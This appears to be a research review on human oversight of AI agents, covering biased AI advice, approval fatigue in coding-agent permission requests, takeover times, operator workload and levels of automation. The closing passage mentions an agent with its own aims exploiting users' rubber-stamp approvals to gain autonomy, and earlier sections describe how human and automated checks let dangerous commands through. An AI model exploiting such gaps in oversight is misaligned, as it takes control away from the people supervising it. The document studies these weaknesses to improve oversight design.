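*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis, describes an experiment in which people sorted patients during a simulated pandemic. In its decision-support design, either a biased or an unbiased agent advised them without explaining its advice. Participants did not correct for the bias, so it carried over into the team's decisions. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports on the same question using a similar simulation. The evidence is exploratory, and people might have noticed the bias if the agent had given its reasons.

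A much larger experiment suggests that reasons would not have been enough. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already either added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

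Some of the professionals decided alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so people could see how many points an applicant gained for being a man.

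People followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. They overrode both systems often, but the discriminatory one no more often than the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. However, those preferences affected choices about equally whether people had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. People seem to have brought their usual biases to the task, and the fair AI neither removed them nor made them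 worse.

The experiment also gave people a financial reason to go along with discrimination. Most would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by deciding for themselves, so rejecting discriminatory advice could cost them money. That makes the result less surprising, though an employee whose bonus depends on results has much the same incentive. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines.

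The professionals also asked for guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for bias, and encouraging people to override only because of factors that only a human can judge. The professionals believed they were better than an AI at assessing an applicant's "soft" qualities. But such judgements are hard to check, so a personal bias could most easily be mistaken for expertise here. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab concluded more broadly that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

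People sometimes reject bad advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public decided how urgently a medical problem needed care. They frequently ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT did not make their decisions more accurate overall, so they may have ignored some of its correct recommendations too. A well-performing symptom-checking app improved their decisions.

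In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice whether they thought it came from an AI or from another person, so replacing the AI with a human adviser would not have solved the problem. Doctors with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the inaccurate advice. Whether a person deserves blame for failing to override a bad decision is a separate question.

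### Approving and interrupting commercial agents

The largest body of data on people stopping agents comes from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

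An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 943 commands that either the testers or the check caught, the testers alone caught six. Using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so the experiment may understate how careful people are. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt their users less. But the gap is very large. The decline over a session also fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

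Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then the user may be deep into a long session, when the testers were least likely to notice a dangerous command.

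The check is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. Arkin's governor also requires an extra step for overrides that could lead to harm.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people pay more attention and give better answers when asked a few substantial questions rather than hundreds of small ones. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. Approving a plan gives users little control if the agent later departs from it.

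Experienced users also supervise differently, approving individual actions less often and stepping in more often when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from before the default changed, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but it could also mean that people who no longer check each step have more mistakes to interrupt.

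The agent also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
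| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude itself sorted these reasons into categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. None of the common reasons on either side is moral. In a wider sample that included other companies' uses of Claude, nearly half of the agents' actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An agent that asks which of two programming approaches to take has detected that it lacks information. But the hospital agent that gave the bed to patient A had all the information it was built to look for, so nothing prompted it to stop and ask.

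## The time and context a person needs to take over

A person who halts, overrides or takes over an agent's decision can affect the outcome only while it is still open. In the surgical case from 2020, the surgeon's answer is useless once the complication has become irreversible. The NATO research group's demand that people make informed choices early enough can therefore take the form of an inequality:

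detection + alert + understanding + deliberation + action < *T*

Here *T* is the time from when a moral decision arises until the person can no longer change the outcome. The terms on the left are also lengths of time, and the team design affects all of them.

| Term | What it covers | How the team design affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone recognises the decision as a moral one | Depends on the person's attention in the unaided and explained designs, and on the agent's moral sensitivity in the joint design and dynamic task allocation |
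| Alert | The message reaches the person, who becomes free to deal with it | Zero if the person noticed the decision; longest if the person is on standby and busy with other work |
| Understanding | The person regains a grasp of the situation | Shortest in the unaided design, where the person has followed the work; longest in the joint design |
| Deliberation | The person weighs the options and chooses | Shorter if the agent rules out options or gives advice, unless the person stops to check the agent's reasoning |
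| Action | The person carries out the choice and it takes effect | Impossible in supervised autonomy, where the supervisor cannot step in |

The following invented numbers show how a design can save time at one step and lose more at another. Suppose the complication becomes irreversible after 180 seconds. In the joint design, the robot might take 5 seconds to detect the conflict with the patient's wishes. The surgeon then takes 30 seconds to leave other work, 60 to understand the case, 45 to decide and 20 to act. The total is 160 seconds, just within the limit. In the unaided design, the surgeon has no other work to leave and might take only 15 seconds to understand the case. If the surgeon notices the conflict in 5 seconds, the total is 85 seconds. If noticing it takes two minutes, the total is 200 seconds, which is too late.

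Designers can also make *T* longer. If the robot predicts the complication a minute before it happens, the surgeon gains a minute. A machine that can reach a safe state also gives the person more time. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), an automated vehicle with a problem it can't solve notifies a remote operator while it is already bringing itself to safety. The operator usually takes over from a standstill, so an operator who is slow to understand the situation delays the passengers but seldom endangers them.

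### Situation awareness

A person who takes over has to regain situation awareness. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) uses the researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels. People perceive the things around them, comprehend what these mean, and project what will happen next. For example, a surgeon perceives blood, comprehends which vessel it comes from, and projects that the patient's blood pressure will soon fall.

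Endsley describes situation awareness as something people build up continuously during a task. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that a remote operator who has just connected to a driverless car has had no chance to do this. A surgeon on standby is in much the same position.

The higher levels take longer to reach. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge how fast the other cars were going.

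In field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles, also cited by Mutzenich and colleagues, remote operators took about 29 seconds to gain situation awareness when they knew that the vehicle's plan had failed. When the vehicle requested help but could not specify the cause, they took 162 seconds on average. Some of this gap may exist because a problem that the vehicle can't identify is probably harder for a person too. Even so, a handover should begin with the reason for the request, if the agent can identify it.

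### What a handover must convey

Van der Waa and colleagues' list of progress, threats, opportunities and context applies to any handover. For a moral decision, the person also needs to know who is affected and what those people want. In the surgical case, a complete handover could look like this:

| Item | What the surgeon needs to know |
|---|---|
| Reason for the call | The planned repair conflicts with the patient's stated wishes |
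| Threats and time left | The complication becomes irreversible in about two minutes |
| Progress | What the robot has done, and what it has started but not finished |
| Options | Repairing the damage or leaving it, the likely results of each, and what the robot will do if nobody answers |
| Affected people | The patient, and anyone else whose treatment depends on this operation |
| Known wishes | What the patient said about quality of life, when, and with which condition in mind |
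| Gaps | Whether the patient ever considered this particular complication |

At about four words a second, a surgeon needs 50 seconds to read a 200-word handover, before looking at the operation itself. The handover should therefore begin with why the robot called and how much time is left, so that a surgeon who has to stop reading early still knows both.

The person can also get some of the information earlier. A surgeon who reads the patient's wishes before the operation needs only a reminder during it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that drivers had better situation awareness if they received an early warning to start watching the road, or spoken guidance on where to look. A surgical robot could similarly warn the surgeon that a difficult stage is coming, before it is clear whether the surgeon will have to decide anything.

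### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of takeover come from automated driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it requests a takeover or something dangerous happens. The takeover time is how long the driver then needs to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

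Takeover time depended heavily on what drivers were doing beforehand. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. People were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so the average takeover time may be too low for someone who rarely has to take over. In a handful of studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after an alert they could hear or feel than after one they could only see.

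Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicted a takeover time of 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in an otherwise similar one with little urgency. People with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. The left side of the inequality therefore depends partly on *T*, and a driver who took over slowly in a calm situation may have been able to do it faster.

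Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly. Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of takeovers, not their quality, and they note that some studies found hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. It also cites a study in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

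*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared recommended warning times with observed takeover times. In a selection of these studies, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended warnings gave them 6 seconds more than that. But drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

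Newer evidence from real roads shows that danger can continue to grow after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead. They calculated the time to collision, the distance between the vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. In 78.5 per cent of cases, this time fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

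Even when a driver brakes well, a car keeps closing the gap until its brakes have slowed it enough, so the action term has to include the time the action takes to work. Wang and Zhou estimate that the median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

Sometimes a warning gives a driver less time than they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that warned the driver about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who relied on that warning would have had less than a fifth of the average takeover time.

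### Why moral understanding takes longer

Experienced drivers have practised braking and steering for years, and can start doing either before they fully understand the situation. Liang and colleagues note that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because this is largely a reflex. They prefer a stricter measure, the time to the first conscious input, but even this ends when the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 percent. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites evidence that drivers who have already taken over still need more time to perceive everything relevant.

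A driver also knows what to aim for, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash. In a moral decision, the person taking over may first have to decide what the aim is. The surgeon can see the bleeding but has to learn the patient's wishes from a record or from someone who remembers them. Even then, the surgeon has to resolve a conflict between the patient's welfare and autonomy, which can't be done by reflex.

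Driving times are therefore best treated as a minimum. A hospital that found its surgeons could take hold of the controls within three seconds would have measured only part of the action term. Designers need to measure how long people take to give a considered answer to realistic cases, and plan for slow answers as well as average ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times varied more in the conditions where the average was longer. If moral decisions follow the same pattern, a design that allows only the average time will often give people too little time.

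### How many agents one person can oversee

So far we have assumed that the person has only one decision to deal with. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. A simple calculation shows how quickly that attention runs out.

Suppose each surveillance drone requires three decisions an hour, and the operator needs 90 seconds for each. Ten drones take up 10 × 3 × 90 = 2,700 seconds an hour, or 75 per cent of the operator's time. Fourteen drones would take 3,780 seconds, but an hour has only 3,600.

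Trouble starts well before fourteen, because decisions don't arrive at convenient intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, the time each one takes also varies randomly around 90 seconds, and the operator deals with them in order. If *u* is the share of the operator's time that is occupied, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator even looks at a decision as

*u* / (1 − *u*) × 90 seconds

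| Drones | Share of time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 54 seconds |
| 8 | 60% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| 12 | 90% | 13 minutes 30 seconds |
| 13 | 97.5% | 58 minutes 30 seconds |
| 14 | 105% | Grows without limit |

With ten drones, a decision waits 270 seconds on average, three times as long as it takes to make, even though the operator seems to have a quarter of each hour free. About one decision in seven waits more than ten minutes. This wait is part of the alert term, so when a drone detects someone about to attack a passer-by, the operator's answer will usually come too late.

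The average wait with ten drones would be half as long if every decision took exactly 90 seconds. But real decisions tend to come in clusters, as when a fight breaks out in view of several drones, and that makes waits longer. Handling urgent decisions first helps if the drones can identify them, but the other decisions then wait longer. False alarms also add to the wait.

Good handovers let one person manage more drones. In the field trials where the vehicle couldn't specify its problem, operators needed 162 seconds to understand each case. At that rate, understanding the cases from seven drones would take up about 95 per cent of the hour, before any time for deliberation.

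### Too little to do

Giving the operator fewer drones shortens the queue but leaves the operator watching passively for longer. One drone that raises three decisions an hour occupies the operator for only four and a half minutes of that hour. Liang and colleagues point out that prolonged passive monitoring can cause fatigue even in people who aren't sleepy, and that this leaves them less able to regain situation awareness.

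People can also watch without being ready to act. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes a test-track study in which 38 per cent of drivers did nothing when their automated car drifted into the next lane. More than 30 per cent failed to avoid a crash with a stationary object. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and the drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some may have seen the danger and expected the car to deal with it, so boredom may not explain why they failed to act. A camera that checks whether a supervisor is looking at the screen would not detect this problem.

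The joint design avoids passive watching, but it requires a longer alert, and the operator takes longer to return to the situation. An organisation could also give each operator enough agents to stay attentive but not so many that a queue forms. In the drone example, five to eight might be reasonable if most decisions can wait a minute or two. This doesn't work when moral decisions are very rare, because an operator would need hundreds of agents to keep busy and could not know much about any of them.

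### Deciding in advance

Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomous machines: the connection to an operator may be too poor, events may move too fast, or there may be too many machines for the people available. The inequality is most likely to fail in these same conditions. Assigning the decision to a person anyway would not give them control and could make them a scapegoat.

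Van Diggelen and colleagues propose prior control instead. Before a surveillance flight, for example, an operator can forbid the drone from flying low over civilians. The operator then deliberates on the ground, where *T* doesn't limit the deliberation. The drone still has to detect the civilians and climb in time, but no person has to respond during the flight.

Prior control also reduces interruptions. When van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with a robot in virtual reality, some said that control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. The researchers therefore made limiting communication a requirement and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. However, the soldiers also felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of sight, and giving instructions in advance doesn't provide that information.

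People who make moral decisions in advance know less about the situation than those who decide when a problem arises. Van Diggelen and colleagues still recommend making as many of these decisions as possible in advance, but with realtime control, exercised when a moral problem arises, for last-minute changes. Designers can also restrict when a machine may act alone. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, fires autonomously only in open water and against fast incoming missiles. Targets are easy to identify there, and falling debris does less harm.

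### The torpedo and the ferry

Van Diggelen and colleagues use the guided torpedo as a clear example of a machine that carries out a moral decision without making one. The example becomes less clear if the target area changes after launch.

Suppose a commander fires at a warship with no other ships nearby, and the torpedo needs six minutes to reach it. Three minutes after launch, a passenger ferry comes close to the warship, and the torpedo continues towards its target. The torpedo has no freedom to interpret its instructions, so by van Diggelen and colleagues' standard it makes no moral decision. That standard correctly identifies the commander as the one who made the decision. But it doesn't establish that the decision still applies, because the commander never decided to attack a warship with a ferry beside it.

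Van Diggelen and colleagues also state a stricter condition that excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. Taken literally, this would rule out even the original torpedo, because its steering determines whether it hits. A more workable condition is that the machine may carry out a decision only while the facts that justified it remain true, which requires a person or a system to check those facts.

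If the torpedo has a communication link, the commander can call it off, and the inequality applies again with *T* at three minutes. The crew might need 60 seconds to notice the ferry and 20 to alert the commander, who might need 30 to understand the situation and 30 to decide. The torpedo might take another 10 to turn away. The total is 150 seconds, which is within the three minutes available. If the ferry had appeared a minute later, only 120 seconds would have been available, which is too few to call off the torpedo.

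Without a link to the torpedo, the commander can give it a conditional instruction before launch, such as to turn away if another vessel comes within 500 metres of the target. The torpedo still only carries out the commander's decision, provided its sensors can detect the vessel. It will also turn away if the vessel is an enemy escort, which the commander has to accept in advance. An instruction to turn away if the danger to civilians becomes disproportionate would avoid that problem, but the torpedo would then have to weigh lives against a military aim, and so make the moral decision itself.

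If the torpedo can neither receive a message nor recognise a ferry, the commander has to consider the chance that a ferry will appear before deciding to launch. Suppose civilian vessels enter the area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives during a six-minute run is about 5 per cent, which a commander might accept for an important target. Van Diggelen and colleagues also mention a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular kind of ship. If the mine lies in the same water for two days, civilian vessels will almost certainly enter the area, and one of them could be beside the target when the mine explodes.

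## How the team designs map onto levels of automation

A guided torpedo steers itself from launch to impact, so most people would call it highly automated, even though a commander decides to attack. Engineers usually describe such machines by their level of automation, on a scale from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. A single level describes the team designs poorly because it doesn't separate the ordinary work from the moral decisions.

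### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that did this work alone, so the practical question was how much a computer could take over from the operator. Researchers usually quote the levels in a wording from 2000, which amounts to this:

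| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
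| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5, the hospital agent would leave the last bed empty until the doctor approved its choice of patient. At level 6, the agent's chosen patient would get the bed unless the doctor objected in time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. None of the ten levels covers stopping an agent that has already started.

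The scale mostly covers choosing and acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A surgical robot could monitor a blood vessel, predict when damage will become irreversible, leave the choice of treatment to the surgeon, and then make the repair itself. Choosing an action would be barely automated, and the other three functions would be highly automated. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far, since automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it.

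### In, on and off the loop

Verhagen and colleagues use a simpler scheme based on the person's role. A person is "in the loop" if the agent needs their informed approval for everything it does, "on the loop" if they monitor the agent and influence it when necessary, and "off the loop" if the agent works without any human involvement.

Older research defines the loop differently. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) count people as out of the loop if their task is to watch for a critical event, decide whether to intervene, or accept or reject what a computer does. By that definition, a doctor who approves each assignment is out of the loop, although Verhagen and colleagues would count the same doctor as in it. Verhagen and colleagues are describing the person's authority, while Kaber and Endsley are describing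 how actively the person takes part in the work. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had all the authority they needed, but many were probably no longer following the work.

### Placing the designs

The table below gives each design separate levels for ordinary work and moral decisions. It also includes prior control.

| Design | Level in ordinary work | Level in moral decisions | What the agent contributes to a moral decision | Who notices that a decision is moral | The person's position |
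|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 6–7 | 1 | Nothing | Person | On the loop, then in it |
| Explained | 8 | 2 | Information and analysis | Person | On the loop, then in it |
| Joint | 9 | 3–4 | Information, analysis and part of the choice | Agent | Off the loop, then in it |
| Autonomous | 10 | 10 | All four functions | Agent | Off the loop |
| Decision support | 4 | 4 | Analysis and a suggested choice | Person | In the loop |
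| Dynamic task allocation | 6–7 | 1–2 | Information and analysis | Agent, though the person can correct it | On the loop |
| Supervised autonomy | 7 | 7 | All four functions | Agent | Off the loop, though watching |
| Prior control | 7–10 | 1, before the work starts | Information and action | Person, in advance | In the loop beforehand, then on or off it |

The division of work in the first seven rows comes from van der Waa and colleagues, and prior control comes from van Diggelen and colleagues. The numbers and the positions in the last column are inferences from who does what, except for the position of dynamic task allocation, which Verhagen and colleagues place on the loop.

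Some of these placements are debatable. The unaided design is at level 6 if an operator can see a drone's planned actions in advance, but at level 7 if a surgeon sees the robot's movements only as they happen. The placement by Verhagen and colleagues fits only part of the work, because once their agent hands over a decision, it needs the person's answer, which puts the person in the loop for that decision. In supervised autonomy, the supervisor watches everything but cannot influence it, so "on the loop" would overstate the supervisor's control.

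In the joint design, the levels of automation for moral decisions and ordinary work are far apart. The agent makes no moral decisions alone, but it does the ordinary work at level 9 because the person hears nothing until the agent decides to call. Averaging the two levels would give about 6, which would wrongly imply that the surgeon can veto each of the robot's actions.

The level also changes during the task. In the surgical case, the robot works at level 9 until it recognises the conflict with the patient's wishes, drops to level 3 or 4 while it and the surgeon decide, and then returns to level 9. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a variant of prior control in which the person decides before the mission and can decide again at the last moment. A level can describe either decision, but the scale cannot show that the second may replace the first.

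None of the scales has an equivalent of the column for who notices moral decisions. But a moral decision is made at the level in the third column only if someone recognises it as moral. Otherwise the agent treats it as ordinary work. If the agent in a joint design notices 90 per cent of moral decisions, it makes the other 10 per cent at level 9, without telling anyone. In the unaided design, a missed decision goes ahead at level 6 or 7, so the person has some chance of seeing what happened.

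### One design, many thresholds

Verhagen and colleagues' two firefighting agents use the same design and equations, so they belong in the same row of the table. But the agent with the lower handover threshold gave people about 71 per cent of the decisions, and the other gave them about 19 per cent.

More extreme thresholds would change the division of work further, though the design would still be dynamic task allocation. The sensitivity scores run from 0 to 6. With a threshold of 0, the agent would hand over every decision with any moral sensitivity, and the person would make most of the decisions. With a threshold of 6, the agent would hand over none, and the person would have to find and take back each moral decision.

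The threshold also determines when the level of automation changes. For a critically injured victim far from the fire in a hot building, the agent with the lower threshold hands over the rescue decision about half an hour earlier than the other agent. During that half hour, the two agents handle the same decision at different levels of automation.

A useful description would therefore give the share of decisions made at each level and the rule for moving a decision from one level to another. In research on variable autonomy, where an agent's freedom changes during the work, Verhagen and colleagues list similar points to settle: which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when.

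### The dispute over levels

Critics had attacked levels of automation long before anyone tried to apply them to moral decisions. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reviewed the military's work on levels of autonomy and found it of little help to designers. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with people. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because some of its functions may need a person while others don't. The task force recommended that designers instead decide how to divide particular functions between people and computers at each stage of a mission.

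The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) to criticise the idea of autonomy more broadly in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. In University of Colorado Boulder's summary of their list, the second myth is that autonomy has clearly separated levels. Another myth is that autonomy has only one dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control.

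This distinction matters for moral decisions because two surgical robots could get the same rating on a single scale of autonomy even though only one is a danger to patients. One robot might be able to weigh a patient's welfare against their wishes very well but have no permission to act on its conclusion, while the dangerous one might have full permission to act and no understanding of the patient's wishes.

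A 2018 journal issue brought together critics and defenders of levels of automation. David Kaber, who had helped develop a scale of levels, opened it by reviewing the criticisms. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one of these is that levels do not identify who is responsible. For instance, two hospitals could both run an agent at level 6 even if a doctor is responsible for missed vetoes at one and nobody is at the other.

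Kaber conceded that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and he wanted research to move from artificial tasks to the problems of real designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed, drawing on about twenty years of studies in realistic simulators, where such models had predicted performance poorly.

Mica Endsley defended levels of automation in the same journal with *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argues that designers have to decide how much of each function to automate, whatever they call the result, and that this choice affects how well people understand the system and recover when it fails.

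Endsley's defence and the Defense Science Board's criticism are partly compatible. Designers have to choose how a particular decision gets made, and a level is a convenient name for that choice. The criticism applies when someone uses the level to label a whole system. The harder disagreement is over whether levels predict how well people perform.

### Performance in routine work and after failures

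The usual argument for intermediate levels of automation is that they keep people involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. After a failure, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

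That last result is a reason for caution about the joint design, where the agent may suggest options for the surgeon to consider. But generating options is only part of deciding together, and the task had no moral content. Combining two lists of treatments may also be easier than coordinating with a computer in a fast-moving simulation.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when the automation covers later functions, such as choosing and carrying out actions, or does more within a function. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people knew less about the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to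 choosing actions.

The explained and joint designs lie on either side of that boundary. In the explained design, the agent describes what is at stake, while in the joint design it may also suggest or rule out options. The meta-analysis therefore gives some reason to expect surgeons to cope better with a mistaken explanation than with a mistaken suggestion. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiments used tasks with known right answers.

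How much the trade-off matters depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more automated design raises the share of good outcomes from 92 to 98 per cent in routine cases, but lowers it from 80 to 40 per cent when the automation fails. If *f* is the share of cases in which it fails, the more automated design is better on average when

6 × (1 − *f*) > 40 × *f*

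This is true as long as *f* is below about 13 per cent. But failing to notice a moral decision may do far more harm than a routine error. If a bad outcome after such a failure counts 50 times as much, the 40 becomes 2,000, and the limit on *f* drops to about 0.3 per cent. An agent that misses one moral decision in every 500 assignments would then still be worth the extra automation, but one that misses two would not.

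*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), by the two researchers who had answered Kaber, reported that the trade-off did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not properly tested it. The trade-off is well supported in laboratory tasks but uncertain among trained crews, who can rely on colleagues, procedures and years of practice. Surgeons and firefighters are more like those crews than like the usual laboratory participants.

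How the level of automation changes may also matter. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis, describes an experiment in which 40 novices did a simulated air traffic control task while a computer monitored their workload and adjusted the automation. During the automated periods, people did better when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it. They also did better when the automation gathered information than when it made decisions. The four automation groups and the control group had only about eight people each. If the benefit of suggesting a change extends to handovers, it might be better for an agent to ask whether the doctor can take a decision before passing it on, when there is time to wait for an answer.

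### Levels defined by the user's role

Developers of AI agents have produced a new set of scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | The user's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
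| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and can pause the agent but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The model and its tools are the same at every level. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At level 4, the agent chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation. The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a simple one can run unsupervised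 on a narrow task. Bradshaw and colleagues drew a similar distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency.

Roles suit the team designs better than the older levels because they describe what the person does. But a person in these teams can still have more than one role. In the joint design, the surgeon is little more than an observer during ordinary work and isn't guaranteed an off-switch. The surgeon becomes a collaborator when the robot calls. In decision support, the doctor is an operator throughout. A supervisor in supervised autonomy has less power than a level 5 user, who can at least shut the agent down.

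The roles also depend on the agent identifying which decisions matter. Feng and colleagues ask how a level 1 agent can reliably detect that a choice depends on the user's preferences, and how a level 4 agent can identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Both questions are close to the problem of moral sensitivity, which arises near the top of the scale as well as at the bottom. They also worry that users at level 4 will approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

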